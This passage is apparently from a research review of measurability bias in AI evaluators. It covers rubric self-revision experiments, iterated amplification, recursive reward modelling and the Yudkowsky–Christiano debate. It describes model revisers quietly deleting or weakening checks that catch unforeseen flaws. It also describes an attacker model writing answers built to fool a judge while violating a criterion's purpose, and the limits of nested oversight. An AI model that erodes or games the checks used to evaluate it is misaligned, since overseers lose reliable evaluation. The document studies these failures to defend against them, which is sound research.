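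The study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues has a similar gap. Their model scored 73.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the first round, which had no length penalty. Its score fell to 66.4 in the second round, when the penalty began, and to 65.8 in the third. A length penalty could discourage a model from writing out its working, but the self-rewarding Llama 2 model's GSM8K score also fell, from 60.3 to 57.7, without one. Repeated preference training may therefore be enough to cause some decline.

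RECURSE gives somewhat better evidence. Giving the checker its own answer format prevented it from getting easy reward through a habit of answering YES. But late in training, the checker began grading mediocre reasoning 3 or 4 and sometimes invented quotations to justify those grades. Liu and colleagues had warned that other shortcuts could remain. The separate format worked for more than a hundred steps, though, so it was still worthwhile.

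A length penalty could even increase the bias toward measurable evidence. In an invented example, a judge gives a proposal 0.10 of extra reward for an 80-character milestone and 0.30 for a 600-character argument about long-term importance. Without a penalty, both are worth adding. With a penalty of 0.0006 per character, the milestone still adds 0.052, but the argument lowers the total by 0.06. Training would then favour proposals that kept the milestones and dropped the argument. This can happen whenever measurable evidence earns more reward per character. A developer who adds a length penalty would therefore need to check whether the preference for milestones has changed, by comparing matched pairs of proposals of equal length.

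## When evaluators rewrite their own criteria

An evaluator's bias can change from round to round even if nobody retrains the evaluator. Many evaluators apply a written rubric, and developers often ask a model to review and improve it. Restarting from the base model doesn't protect against bias here, because any bias in the rubric's text passes to the next round.

A rubric splits a broad judgement into questions that a judge can answer separately. The funder's question, "Is this proposal worth supporting?", might become three checks. Does the budget add up? Does every part of the project end with a dated deliverable? Would the answer to its main question change what other researchers do? The judge answers Yes or No to each, and under an all-must-pass rule a single No rejects the proposal. A long rubric can therefore reject many good proposals. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 per cent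 of good proposals, and the errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of good proposals pass.

In each round of the loop, a model reads the current rubric, looks for gaps and unclear wording, and writes a new version for the judge to apply. Of the funder's three checks, the model will probably flag the one about other researchers as unclear. It could delete that check or replace it with "Does the proposal cite at least three recent papers that call for this work?" Either change would make the rubric clearer but also bias it toward measurable evidence.

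### Four rounds of self-review

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports the experiment closest to this situation. The researchers invented twelve company cloud systems, each with two planted security weaknesses, and wrote an inventory of each system. They prepared nine reports on each system in the style of an automated security reviewer. Of the 108 reports, 36 were correct and 72 had a flaw, such as a missed weakness, an invented one or an exaggerated attack.

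Twelve of the flawed reports were harder to catch. The researchers made each one by adding another real weakness to the inventory and leaving an otherwise correct report unchanged, so that the report omitted that weakness. The models that reviewed the rubrics never saw the longer inventories. A rubric could catch these omissions only if one of its checks covered weaknesses that its author hadn't foreseen.

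The experiment had two starting rubrics. Although one was written by hand, it was still a closed list, with six checks per system. It passed 97 per cent of correct reports and caught all 60 of the other flaws, but none of the twelve unforeseen omissions.

The other rubric began as a draft by the model Claude Opus 5.5. The draft passed only 5.6 per cent of correct reports, because it required extras such as advice on fixing the problem. The researchers then showed Opus 36 reports from four of the systems, each labelled pass or fail, and asked it to work out the standard behind the labels. Opus made advice optional and added an open check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The new version passed about 83 per cent of correct reports and caught every flaw. On the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels, it passed 75 per cent of correct reports.

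Three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, then reviewed both rubrics in four rounds without labels. They had instructions to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. Sonnet judged the reports throughout. The table shows percentages at the start, after round two and after round four.

| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unforeseen omissions caught |
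|---|---|---|
| Opus, first run | 97 → 6 → 6 | 100 → 17 → 25 |
| Opus, second run | 97 → 11 → 11 | 100 → 17 → 8 |
| Sonnet | 97 → 81 → 64 | 100 → 83 → 25 |
| Haiku | 97 → 14 → 6 | 100 → 83 → 67 |
| Opus, fixed number of checks | 97 → 75 → 72 | 100 → 17 → 17 |
| Opus, delete or merge only | 97 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Opus deleted the open check for nearly every system and called it "vague" in one of its notes. For a system that stored payroll files, it also objected that the check's example "hinted at nonexistent credential/key weaknesses". The inventory Opus had read contained no such weakness, but the longer version listed a backup account whose access keys nobody had changed for 400 days.

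Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a list of expected items. Haiku also kept it, but for several systems it wrote in the question that the inventory contained no further weakness, so the judge should normally answer Yes.

In all these runs, the rubrics still caught the 60 other flaws, so a developer who tested only for familiar kinds of flaw would have seen no drop in detection.

The hand-written rubric drifted the opposite way and became too strict. In Opus's first run, the number of checks that required advice on fixes rose from 1 to 13 across the twelve systems. For the payroll system, the final rubric also required reports to mention switched-off logging on a second account and at least one minor weakness, such as missing resource locks. All three correct reports failed because they did not meet these demands. The share of unforeseen omissions caught rose from 0 to 92 per cent,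 but mostly because the rubric failed almost every report.

Nearly all the decline in Opus's rubrics came in the first two rounds. This looks more like compounding's alternative, a quick return to a standard Opus already had, much as chains of learners drift toward a shared prior. In the formula b(t+1) = a·b(t) + s, it would mean a small a and a large s. The evidence is limited because most of Opus's scores had little room to fall after round two, but the run with a fixed number of checks levelled off at 72 per cent, well above zero. Sonnet's rubrics were still getting worse in rounds three and four, so they may not have reached their limit.

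The researchers found a similar drift on two public human-labelled datasets. In SummEdits, annotators marked summaries of conversations as consistent or inconsistent with the original. After Opus learned from 46 labelled summaries, its rubric passed 78.4 per cent of the consistent summaries in a separate test set. One round of self-review cut this to 54.9 per cent. Opus wrote that it had "tightened leniency clauses a literal judge could exploit".

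RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries that are either faithful to their sources or partly invented. Labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9 to 71.4 per cent, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46.4 per cent.

All the judges, rubric writers and revisers were Claude models, so other model families might drift differently or not at all. The cloud systems and their labels were synthetic, and most kinds of run happened only once. With twelve unforeseen omissions, one report moves the score by eight points, but the largest drops are still far too big to be noise.

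A drifting rubric can also affect models trained on its verdicts. Ding and colleagues found that small rubric edits could pass ordinary validation and still shift a judge's preferences by up to 27.9 per cent on some tasks, and that the shift carried over into models trained with that judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites this work but didn't test the effect itself.

### Measurability bias or the reviser's taste?

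The researchers attribute both drifts to the reviser's own idea of a good report. They don't discuss measurability, so which of their findings bear on it is open to interpretation.

The demand that reports recommend fixes looks like a matter of taste. Checking whether a report recommends a fix is no easier than checking whether it names the exposed files, so a preference for easily checked evidence wouldn't explain the change. Much of the tightening on SummEdits also looks like taste. Opus added checks about jokes, sarcasm and plans that changed during the conversation, none of which is especially easy to verify.

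The changes to the open check are better evidence of measurability bias. That check asks about "any other real weakness", which a judge can't tick off against a list. Opus and Sonnet replaced it with more specific questions, and the new rubrics gave little or no weight to omissions that mattered. When Opus could only delete or merge checks, it kept the open check for all twelve systems. It removed the check only in the runs where it could write something more specific instead. However, the restricted version was run only once, and its stricter rules may have made Opus more cautious in general.

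The RAGTruth result is mixed evidence of measurability bias. Opus had learned from the labels to ignore slight errors in peripheral details, but during self-review it required exact names, numbers and dates "even for minor or peripheral details". Copied figures are among the easiest things to check, so this change could reflect that bias. But Opus also added a check for misleading omissions, which is much harder to apply, so it may simply have preferred a stricter standard.

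Two other things could explain what happened to the open check. First, the instructions asked for less ambiguity, and deleting a vague check is an obvious way to comply. Second, the revisers read only inventories in which the check had nothing to find. Haiku's version fits the second explanation best, because Haiku wrote down the correct answer for the inventory it was shown. A fairer test would show the revisers some systems with a further weakness.

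The open check was also fairly easy to apply, because the judge could compare each report with the inventory. It caught all twelve omissions that way. A judge would have no such inventory for checking whether a research question will matter in ten years. Revisers might be even quicker to remove that kind of check, or they might leave it alone as a matter for expert judgement.

A direct test would take little work. The same judge could apply the starting rubric and the round-four rubric to matched pairs of proposals. Since the judge's weights would be the same, any change in its preference for the checkable proposal in each pair would come from the rubric's text, apart from random variation.

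### Labels, deletions and gates

Opus's own tests didn't reveal the faults in its first draft of the rubric. Before the four-round runs, the researchers had the model write test reports and state the verdict each should get. A judge then applied the rubric, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed from its own. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round. After three rounds, the rubric still passed only 5.6 per cent of the correct reports in the main set. The model had written its "good" test reports to its own standard and included advice on fixes, so they met requirements that other correct reports didn't.

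An ordinary accuracy score could also have hidden the fault. If 90 per cent of the reports in a test set were flawed, the draft would score 89 per cent by failing nearly all of them.

The 36 labels repaired most of the damage because they came from outside the model's own standard. Changing the scoring rule so that a report could pass despite one No also helped, raising the draft's pass rate for correct reports from 5.6 to 69.4 per cent. Three rounds of rewording hadn't changed that rate.

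To find out which checks were useful, the researchers divided responsibility for each failed report among the checks that failed it, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. If the checks are added to the rubric in a random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first failing check is added. If k checks fail the report, each is equally likely to be first, so each gets a share of 1/k. The share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. When only one check fails a flawed report, that check has a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report pass.

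Across the twelve runs in the table, the revisers deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had a unique catch, but that number overstates the loss because a new or merged check often caught the same flaw. In the runs that started from the label-taught rubric, the only flaws lost were unforeseen omissions, at most 11 in any run. Only 2 of the deleted checks had any blame, so the revisers hardly ever removed checks that failed correct reports.

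The simplest protection is to let the model delete or merge checks but never add or tighten them. On the security reports this did no harm, and it cut the hand-written rubric from six checks per system to four. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4 to 70.6 per cent, partly because merging produced longer and more demanding checks, though the drop is only four summaries and could be chance. Under this rule, the model also can't add an open check to a rubric that lacks one.

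A gate is a test that each proposed change must pass before it enters the rubric. The researchers' best gate combined two sets of rules:

- Checks that came from a person or from labels are frozen, so the model can't delete or rewrite them. The gate also rejects new checks that fail more than half of all reports.
- The model can't delete a check with a unique catch on the labelled reports, or add a check that fails a correct one. A rewrite must not cause either problem.

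The researchers tried the combined gate on the ten runs in which the model could do more than delete or merge. In nine of them, quality on eight test systems stayed within five points of its starting level. In the tenth, Sonnet rewrote the open check so heavily that the matching software treated it as new. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 75 to 58 per cent in that run.

Neither set of rules was enough alone. The label-based rules failed to protect the open check because each system had only one unforeseen omission, and the researchers hid a report's label when scoring that report. With the label hidden, the check appeared to catch nothing that other checks missed, so the gate allowed its deletion, and the rubrics caught only 25 to 50 per cent of the omissions. A check on long-term importance could easily be deleted in the same way, since few labelled examples would show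 its value.

Freezing preserves the rubric's existing standard, including any bias in it, so the bias in the formula for b(t) stays steady but doesn't shrink. Freezing can also block improvements. In the RAGTruth run with a fixed number of checks, the label-based rules alone accepted some of Opus's rewrites. The share of faithful responses that passed rose from 71.4 to 85.7 per cent, and the share of invented ones caught rose from 89.3 to 92.9 per cent. The combined gate froze all ten checks, so both shares stayed at their starting values.

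The rule against failing any correct report could even create measurability bias. Judges will sometimes misjudge a good proposal's long-term importance, so a new check on importance would probably fail at least one good proposal and be rejected. A check for dated deliverables would easily be accepted if all the good proposals in the labelled set happened to have them. A rule that weighed the bad proposals a check catches against the good ones it wrongly fails would be fairer to checks that require judgement.

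### When vagueness does useful work

A clearer rubric isn't always better. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one. People normally argue over such terms and have to justify their choices, but the model skips this process. In one of the paper's examples, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that state law had banned for depicting "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer about a borderline case, such as the Bible, hides the fact that the case was difficult.

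Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe interpretive lock-in, in which an early reading of a term becomes the default because later work builds on it. A criteria-rewriting loop could produce this quickly. Suppose the funder's rubric includes the word "important", and a reviser replaces it with "cites at least three recent papers that call for this work". The next reviser sees only the citation rule. It may question whether three is the right number, but it can't tell from the text that the rule was meant to measure importance.

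Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied the principles that Anthropic wrote to guide its models. The judges disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85 per cent of scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as a defect and propose refining the rules until the disagreement disappears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that the rule leaves a real choice open. They would find unanimous judges more troubling, since agreement could hide that choice. The self-review instructions in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* are closer to He and colleagues' view, because they include fixing checks that a different judge might misread.

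*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and a funder does have to decide. One remedy they discuss would fit a rubric loop well. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and cases with inconsistent verdicts go to the people who wrote the policy. A vague check could then stay in the rubric, with people deciding the cases where its wording matters.

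### A judge that learned to do without the model

Turning judgement into something countable can also be the right choice. In *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026), a code-writing model revised a judge for twenty rounds. The judge was a program that scored an AI agent's attempts to buy requested items in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It extracted evidence from the record of each attempt, got an assessment from a language model, and adjusted the resulting score. Teng and colleagues knew the true reward for each training attempt, so they could keep the revisions that predicted it best.

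On 300 clothing tasks not used in this process, the judge's average error fell from 0.1480 to 0.1168, on rewards between 0 and 1. When Teng and colleagues switched off the language model's assessment and ran only the remaining code, the error was about the same, at 0.1153. The revisions had given the program numerical rules that could score an attempt without a new judgement from the model.

That isn't a bias in this task, because WebShop's reward depends on whether the purchase matches the request in features such as product type, colour, size and price. In one example, the agent bought a rug of the right type, colour and price but the wrong size, and the true reward was 0.83. The revised judge also gave it 0.83, while a judge with a fixed rubric gave it 0.32 and reported a price problem that didn't exist. The revised judge was also better at guiding rewrites of a basic shopping program.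 The resulting programs averaged 0.79 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 under the fixed rubric.

The same method could go wrong on research proposals, where counting milestones may be the easiest way to predict the labels. Switching off the language model would then barely reduce measured accuracy, even if the model had been the only part that assessed long-term importance. Teng and colleagues say that they haven't tested the judge under changed reward criteria or on outcomes that depend on information it can't observe. A project's value in ten years is one such outcome.

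The language model in their system also wrote explanations of what had gone wrong. Shopping programs improved with these explanations averaged 0.69 on new tasks, compared with 0.66 for those improved with only a score. With so few runs, that difference may be due to chance.

### Rubrics that improved with outside checks

Vague criteria can bias a judge toward fluent answers. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that covers only whether an answer is helpful, factual and clear. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows only 30. Checking the answer against the policy would catch the error, so in this case more attention to checkable evidence would make the judge more accurate.

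Roy and colleagues derived rubrics from pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. At first they favoured criteria that often distinguished the two answers. This method can select a criterion such as length, which separates many pairs even if people prefer the longer answer only about half the time. The researchers then kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. The judges' accuracy in predicting people's choices, averaged over four datasets and three judge models, rose from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent.

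This is a small example of correction, since the selection can remove criteria that are easy to apply but are weak indicators of quality. It also lowered the criteria's average score for form from 4.21 to 3.83 out of five. Roy and colleagues base this score on whether a criterion measures one thing, is observable, has concrete conditions and has a clear scope. A developer who chose between the two rubrics by their form would have picked the one that predicted people's choices less well. The benefit also depended on the judge, and the smallest of the three judge models did better with no rubric.

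In a separate repair, Roy and colleagues tried to make the original rubrics harder to exploit. One model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another checked whether they did so. After the repair, the share of these answers that fooled the judge fell from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. Agreement between judges barely changed, and accuracy in predicting people's choices stayed at about 65 per cent.

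That repair may have increased the bias toward measurable evidence, because the permitted edits included replacing abstract wording with observable signs. Before the repair, the specific wording had helped the attacker by giving it a precise target. A funder's criterion such as "lists a dated deliverable for every work package" would tell applicants exactly what to write.

An adaptive rubric avoids a fixed list by choosing new criteria for each comparison. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge model identify the main differences between two answers and write weighted criteria for them. A general guide tells the model what kinds of criteria to write. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict v from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the first answer. The overall score is a weighted average:

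score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Jia and colleagues report better results than strong trained reward models on four benchmarks, without any training of the judge.

The guide can also be revised, and Jia and colleagues' account of improving it supports the main finding of *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. A model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and they tested each new version on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs and kept the best. They found that an untrained model proposed mostly poor edits, which often made the guide worse, so they trained it to propose edits that improved agreement with the labels. The improvement therefore again relied on human judgements, and the guide could pick up any preference for measurable evidence in those judgements.

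An average has an advantage over an all-must-pass rule because a proposal can do poorly on a legible criterion and still win on importance. But a bias can also enter through the weights. Suppose the first of two proposals is much stronger on dated deliverables (+2, with a weight of 1) and the second is somewhat stronger on importance (−1, with a weight of 3). The weighted average is −0.25, so the second proposal wins. If the judge halves the weight on importance, the average becomes +0.2 and the first proposal wins, even though the criteria are the same.

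The differences a model picks out first may also be the easiest to state, such as forty milestones in one proposal and none in the other. A format swap like the one in the hotel experiment would test this. The judge writes out its criteria and weights each time, so comparing its lists for the two versions would show whether the format changed them.

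## Breaking hard questions into parts

A rubric applies the same questions to every proposal. An evaluator can instead split each hard question in a way that suits that question, give the parts to copies of itself and combine their answers. Together, the copies should judge better than a single copy, and perhaps well enough to detect their predecessor's bias. But the case for the second proposal depends on a judgement about the next ten years, which may be lost when the question is split.

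### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic method for tasks that no person can judge directly, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Training a model on real outcomes in that case would mean waiting ten years for each result, and the funder would wait just as long to learn whether a research question mattered.

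Each round goes as follows:

1. A human expert takes a hard question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The expert can then ask more, up to a fixed number.
3. The expert reads the answers and decides how to answer the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions. This is the distillation step.
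5. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round, so the expert can take on harder questions.

At first the model answers at random and can't help the expert, so it learns only what the expert can answer alone. Once the model can give those simple answers, the expert can combine them into slightly better ones, and the model learns those too. The gain per round can be small. If ten copies of the model working together do 10 per cent better than one, the model still has something to learn.

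The model has to learn what makes a good answer from how the expert combines the parts, because nobody gives it a definition. In the transit example, the expert must weigh costs against benefits and decide which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgements as it learns everything else. An expert who gives dated deliverables too much weight when combining the answers would teach the model to do the same. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data for the main model. Any bias in this imitation also reaches the next round.

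The 2018 experiments used five puzzles and no human expert. In one puzzle, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after the rule is applied, say, twelve times. A program split this into two easier questions: where does the item end up after six steps, and where does the rule lead from there after six more? The trained models solved all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the puzzle. Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question.

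Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into parts. The results also can't show what happens to measurability bias. Every part of every puzzle had one right answer, and right answers to the parts gave a right answer to the whole. All the evidence was legible, so a biased evaluator would have had nothing to neglect.

### Helpers that assist the judge

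*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to evaluation. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict a user's feedback, and an AI agent then trains to earn high predicted feedback. In the recursive version, agents trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the first agent learns from human feedback alone, and each later one depends on feedback from the level below. *New safety research agenda*, which announced the proposal, describes it as an instance of iterated amplification. For the funder's reviewer, one helper might check whether the promised datasets already exist, and another might look up how similar projects turned out.

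The proposal assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They argue that checking becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

An evaluator that picks one of two proposals is answering a question of this kind, so its overseer would have to rely heavily on its explanations. The overseer could check in a minute that a team has named a date for each of its forty deliverables, but might need a decade to check a correct explanation of why a question will matter in ten years. The assumption behind recursive reward modelling is therefore most likely to hold for the kind of evidence that evaluators may already overrate.

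Adding more levels of helpers doesn't guarantee a reliable overseer either. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how many levels of nested oversight give the best chance of success. In its numerical examples, even the best chance is below 52 per cent when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline overseer (a chess player with that advantage would be expected to score about 10 points out of 11), and it falls further for stronger systems. But these figures concern gaps in ability, and a biased evaluator may be no more capable than its overseer.

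### How a stronger overseer could remove the bias

The optimistic view is that measurability bias is a mistake judges make when they are hurried. A single copy given forty milestones and a paragraph about the future relies on the milestones. An overseer that can consult twenty copies has time to consider what the score leaves out.

For the two proposals, an evaluator might start by asking what anyone outside the team will do differently if the team meets all forty milestones. Suppose its copies report that thirty of them are internal steps, such as cleaning data, and that three earlier groups have already released datasets like the promised ones. The milestones are real, but they mostly show that the team is organised. The first evaluator had treated them as if they also showed that the work was worth doing.

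The overseer then asks why the question in the other proposal would matter, since the proposal only asserts that it will. One copy finds four research programmes that have stalled for lack of an answer. Another finds that two of the four have published plans that depend on the answer. A third looks at similar speculative projects in the same field and reports that about a third succeeded. Splitting up the question of importance leaves the proposal unchanged and doesn't settle whether the project will succeed, but it gives an evaluator reasons for the claim of importance, some of which can be checked.

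Finally, the overseer can revise the standard. It might decide that dated deliverables should count only as evidence of a team's competence. It would then review earlier pairs, reverse the verdicts that relied on the old standard and train its successor on the revised verdicts. If each round halved the excess weight on legible evidence and training added none back, a bias of six points would fall to three and then to one and a half. In the formula for b(t), *a* would be 0.5 and *s* would be zero.

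Distillation need not undo this. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model never has to reproduce how the expert split the problem, and may learn to treat it as a whole. A successor could therefore weigh importance properly without working through subquestions every time. But all of this depends on the overseer asking the right questions, and a predecessor that overrates milestones may not think to ask what purpose the milestones serve.

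### How splitting could make the bias worse

Some human skills can't be split into parts without loss. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a critic of his approach. A translator may have learned French from thousands of sentences and be able to use that knowledge only by translating. If nobody in the system is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano says he would split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. He expects that after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system can still learn to draw on human expertise from outside.

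An experienced reviewer's sense of which questions will matter may be like the translator's knowledge of French. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes a similar point about the method's theoretical limit, a vast tree of people consulting one another. If hard problems need flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the method will fall short. The funder's system would probably fail less visibly than the translator's, because a bad translation looks wrong to anyone who knows French, while a report on dated deliverables, budget and staffing can look complete with the most important judgement missing.

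Splitting can also favour generic questions. Christiano wants to split questions partly for security, because a clever argument might mislead anyone who reads all of it. In his provisional analysis, a subquestion is simpler than its parent if many different questions could have led to it. With sixteen parts per question, someone who sees one part should have less than about a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original question. "Does every deliverable have a date?" meets this condition easily, because it could come from almost any application. A useful question about why this particular problem will matter would usually reveal which application it came from.

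The next risk comes when the overseer combines the answers. Suppose it splits the comparison into five parts, three about delivery and two about importance. The proposal with milestones wins on all three delivery parts but loses on both importance parts. If importance deserves 60 per cent of the weight, the other proposal is better, but an overseer that counts the parts picks the one with milestones. Inconclusive answers add to the problem. In the 2018 puzzles, the splitting program returned a question mark when the copies' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Copies that assess long-term importance honestly would often have to return one too, and an overseer that ignores question marks will decide almost entirely on delivery.

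A series of sensible steps can lead to the same result. Christiano gives the example of a system that asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is reasonable on its own, but together they make the system optimise a description that may be wrong. In the funder's case, the questions would be "How could we tell whether a question is important?" and then "Which proposal does better on that test?" If the answer to the first question is a count of recent papers on the topic, the copy that gets the second question will count papers, and it may never learn that the count was only a rough sign of importance.

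Distillation then trains the successor on the verdict without the reasoning that led to it. As with other training on a predecessor's verdicts, the successor can learn the shortcut along with the judgement. It also answers the subquestions in the next round, so a preference for countable evidence in the final verdicts can spread to those answers and compound. If each round moves a fifth of the remaining weight on importance to something easier to check, importance falls from 60 per cent of the verdict to about 31 per cent in three rounds.

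RECURSE offers some evidence against judging in parts, since its checker worked better when it graded the judge's reasoning as a whole than rule by rule. But the change also gave the checker a different answer format from the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

### Yudkowsky's challenges and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long list of objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered them point by point. They were arguing about whether amplification could produce a powerful AI that shares human aims. That is a far harder problem than removing a six-point bias, but several of the objections still apply.

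Yudkowsky starts from the claim that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He imagines people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, without anyone seeing the overall plan. He compares them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them. The room may converse in Chinese, but the man inside can't use it to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky argues that people's good intentions likewise can't shape an overall plan they don't understand.

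Christiano replied that he doesn't rely on good parts automatically making a good whole. He thinks bad behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures, and he hopes to combine weak agents without creating those pressures. For the funder, the objection means that the verdict could favour the milestones even if every copy answered its own part without bias, because nobody asked the question that mattered.

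Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs the second network for longer, and repeats the process. If running longer eventually stops helping, this training can't improve play any further, because it has no outside measure of whether the network's moves win games. The training of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, had such a measure because the rules of Go determine who wins.

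Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thinks people would eventually converge on good enough answers. For measurability bias, the main question is probably whether they would. If people overweight numbers only because numbers are easy to compare, as Chang and colleagues suggest, a reviewer with unlimited time might stop doing so. But if reviewers would still prefer the milestones after long reflection, amplification would preserve that preference, and nothing in the loop would mark it as a mistake.

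Yudkowsky also doubts that agents who each do a small part of the work can together produce a large idea. He describes agents who know only arithmetic in the morning, could learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He asks how any number of them could invent an advanced optimisation technique that has no simple metaphor, unless they were blindly following the steps of a larger program. Christiano answered that he and Yudkowsky should find simpler tasks on which their intuitions differ and test them. Wei Dai made a related argument that corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, is hard to learn in small pieces. The argument won $5,000 in Christiano's contest for objections to his own approach, according to *Prize for probable problems*.

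Another objection is that it is easy to check during training that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid such hidden behavior, but Yudkowsky argues that only a dangerously capable AI could imitate someone so exactly, and that the protection may vanish quickly as the imitation gets worse. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He would have a stronger overseer inspect the weaker agent's reasoning, and would use other methods to find situations in which the agent is likely to behave badly. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

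Measurability bias is a hidden extra preference of this kind. A developer can verify that an evaluator prefers good proposals to poor ones and still not know whether it also favors proposals whose merits are easy to measure. Testing it on pairs of proposals that are equally good but differ in measurability would reveal the bias, but a developer would only think to run that test if they already suspected it.

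The two men didn't resolve the dispute. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme fundamentally can't produce a safe and powerful AI unless someone already has one. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but thought other approaches faced them too.

### Voting removes rare failures but not shared ones

Christiano saw early on that splitting a question makes errors more likely. If a combined answer depends on ten copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly, the whole answer fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. After several rounds, failure could become almost certain. He proposed offsetting this with reliability amplification, which uses several copies to make a decision more dependable.

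In the simplest version, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, two or more are bad only about 0.03 per cent of the time. When just one is bad, the other two may recognise and reject its proposal.

Christiano lists several conditions for a vote among copies to reduce failures. The sound copies must be able to agree on an answer even when many would do. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. The bad copy also mustn't be much cleverer than the others, and failures must be rare and independent. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano writes that if an argument would mislead him, it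 would also mislead ten copies of him, so their failures would not be independent.

A shared preference for milestones doesn't meet that last condition, and a majority vote can even strengthen the preference, as in the earlier example of repeated verdicts. Discussion might help where a vote alone doesn't, if one copy happens to ask what the milestones are for and the others think it's a good question.

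### What happened when people and models tried it

The non-profit Ought tested the idea, which it called factored cognition, with people before language models were good enough to take part. Each participant saw only a small piece of a task. In one trial, participants judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time, without seeing the reviews. They caught some of the false arguments but often disagreed about whether a step was valid. The claims were about what a text said, so even this trial didn't test the kind of judgement that the second proposal needs.

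*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses decomposition inside a loop that trains its own judge. A Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them and a Judge model scores the answers. In each round, the Challenger trains to write tasks on which the Solver scores poorly, and the Solver trains to score better on them. Then the Judge trains on pairs of answers.

Chu and colleagues worried that a Judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so they labelled each pair of answers by how the models had produced it. In half the pairs, the Solver's answer counted as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver had trained to answer well. The other half used amplification, in which the Challenger split the task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answered each one with the whole task in view, and the Challenger combined the results. The combined answer always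 counted as better than the Solver's single-attempt answer.

To check these labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every pair, in both orders. In the first round, it preferred the divided-and-recombined answer only 21.1 per cent of the time. That share stayed below half through the third round, passed it in the fourth and later reached roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Opus preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9 per cent of the time at the start and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks became harder. Since the Judge's training data contained both kinds of pair in equal numbers, only about 54.5 per cent of its first-round labels matched Opus's preferences.

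Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a question helps only once the Solver can reliably handle the parts. If an answer needs five correct parts and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 33 per cent of the time. If each part's chance is 95 per cent, that rises to 77 per cent. A model that would be right half the time in a single attempt gains from a five-way split only if it gets each part right more than about 87 per cent of the time. Clumsy assembly of the parts may also have contributed to the poor start, because the outside judge was told to penalise leftover scaffolding such as subtask labels.

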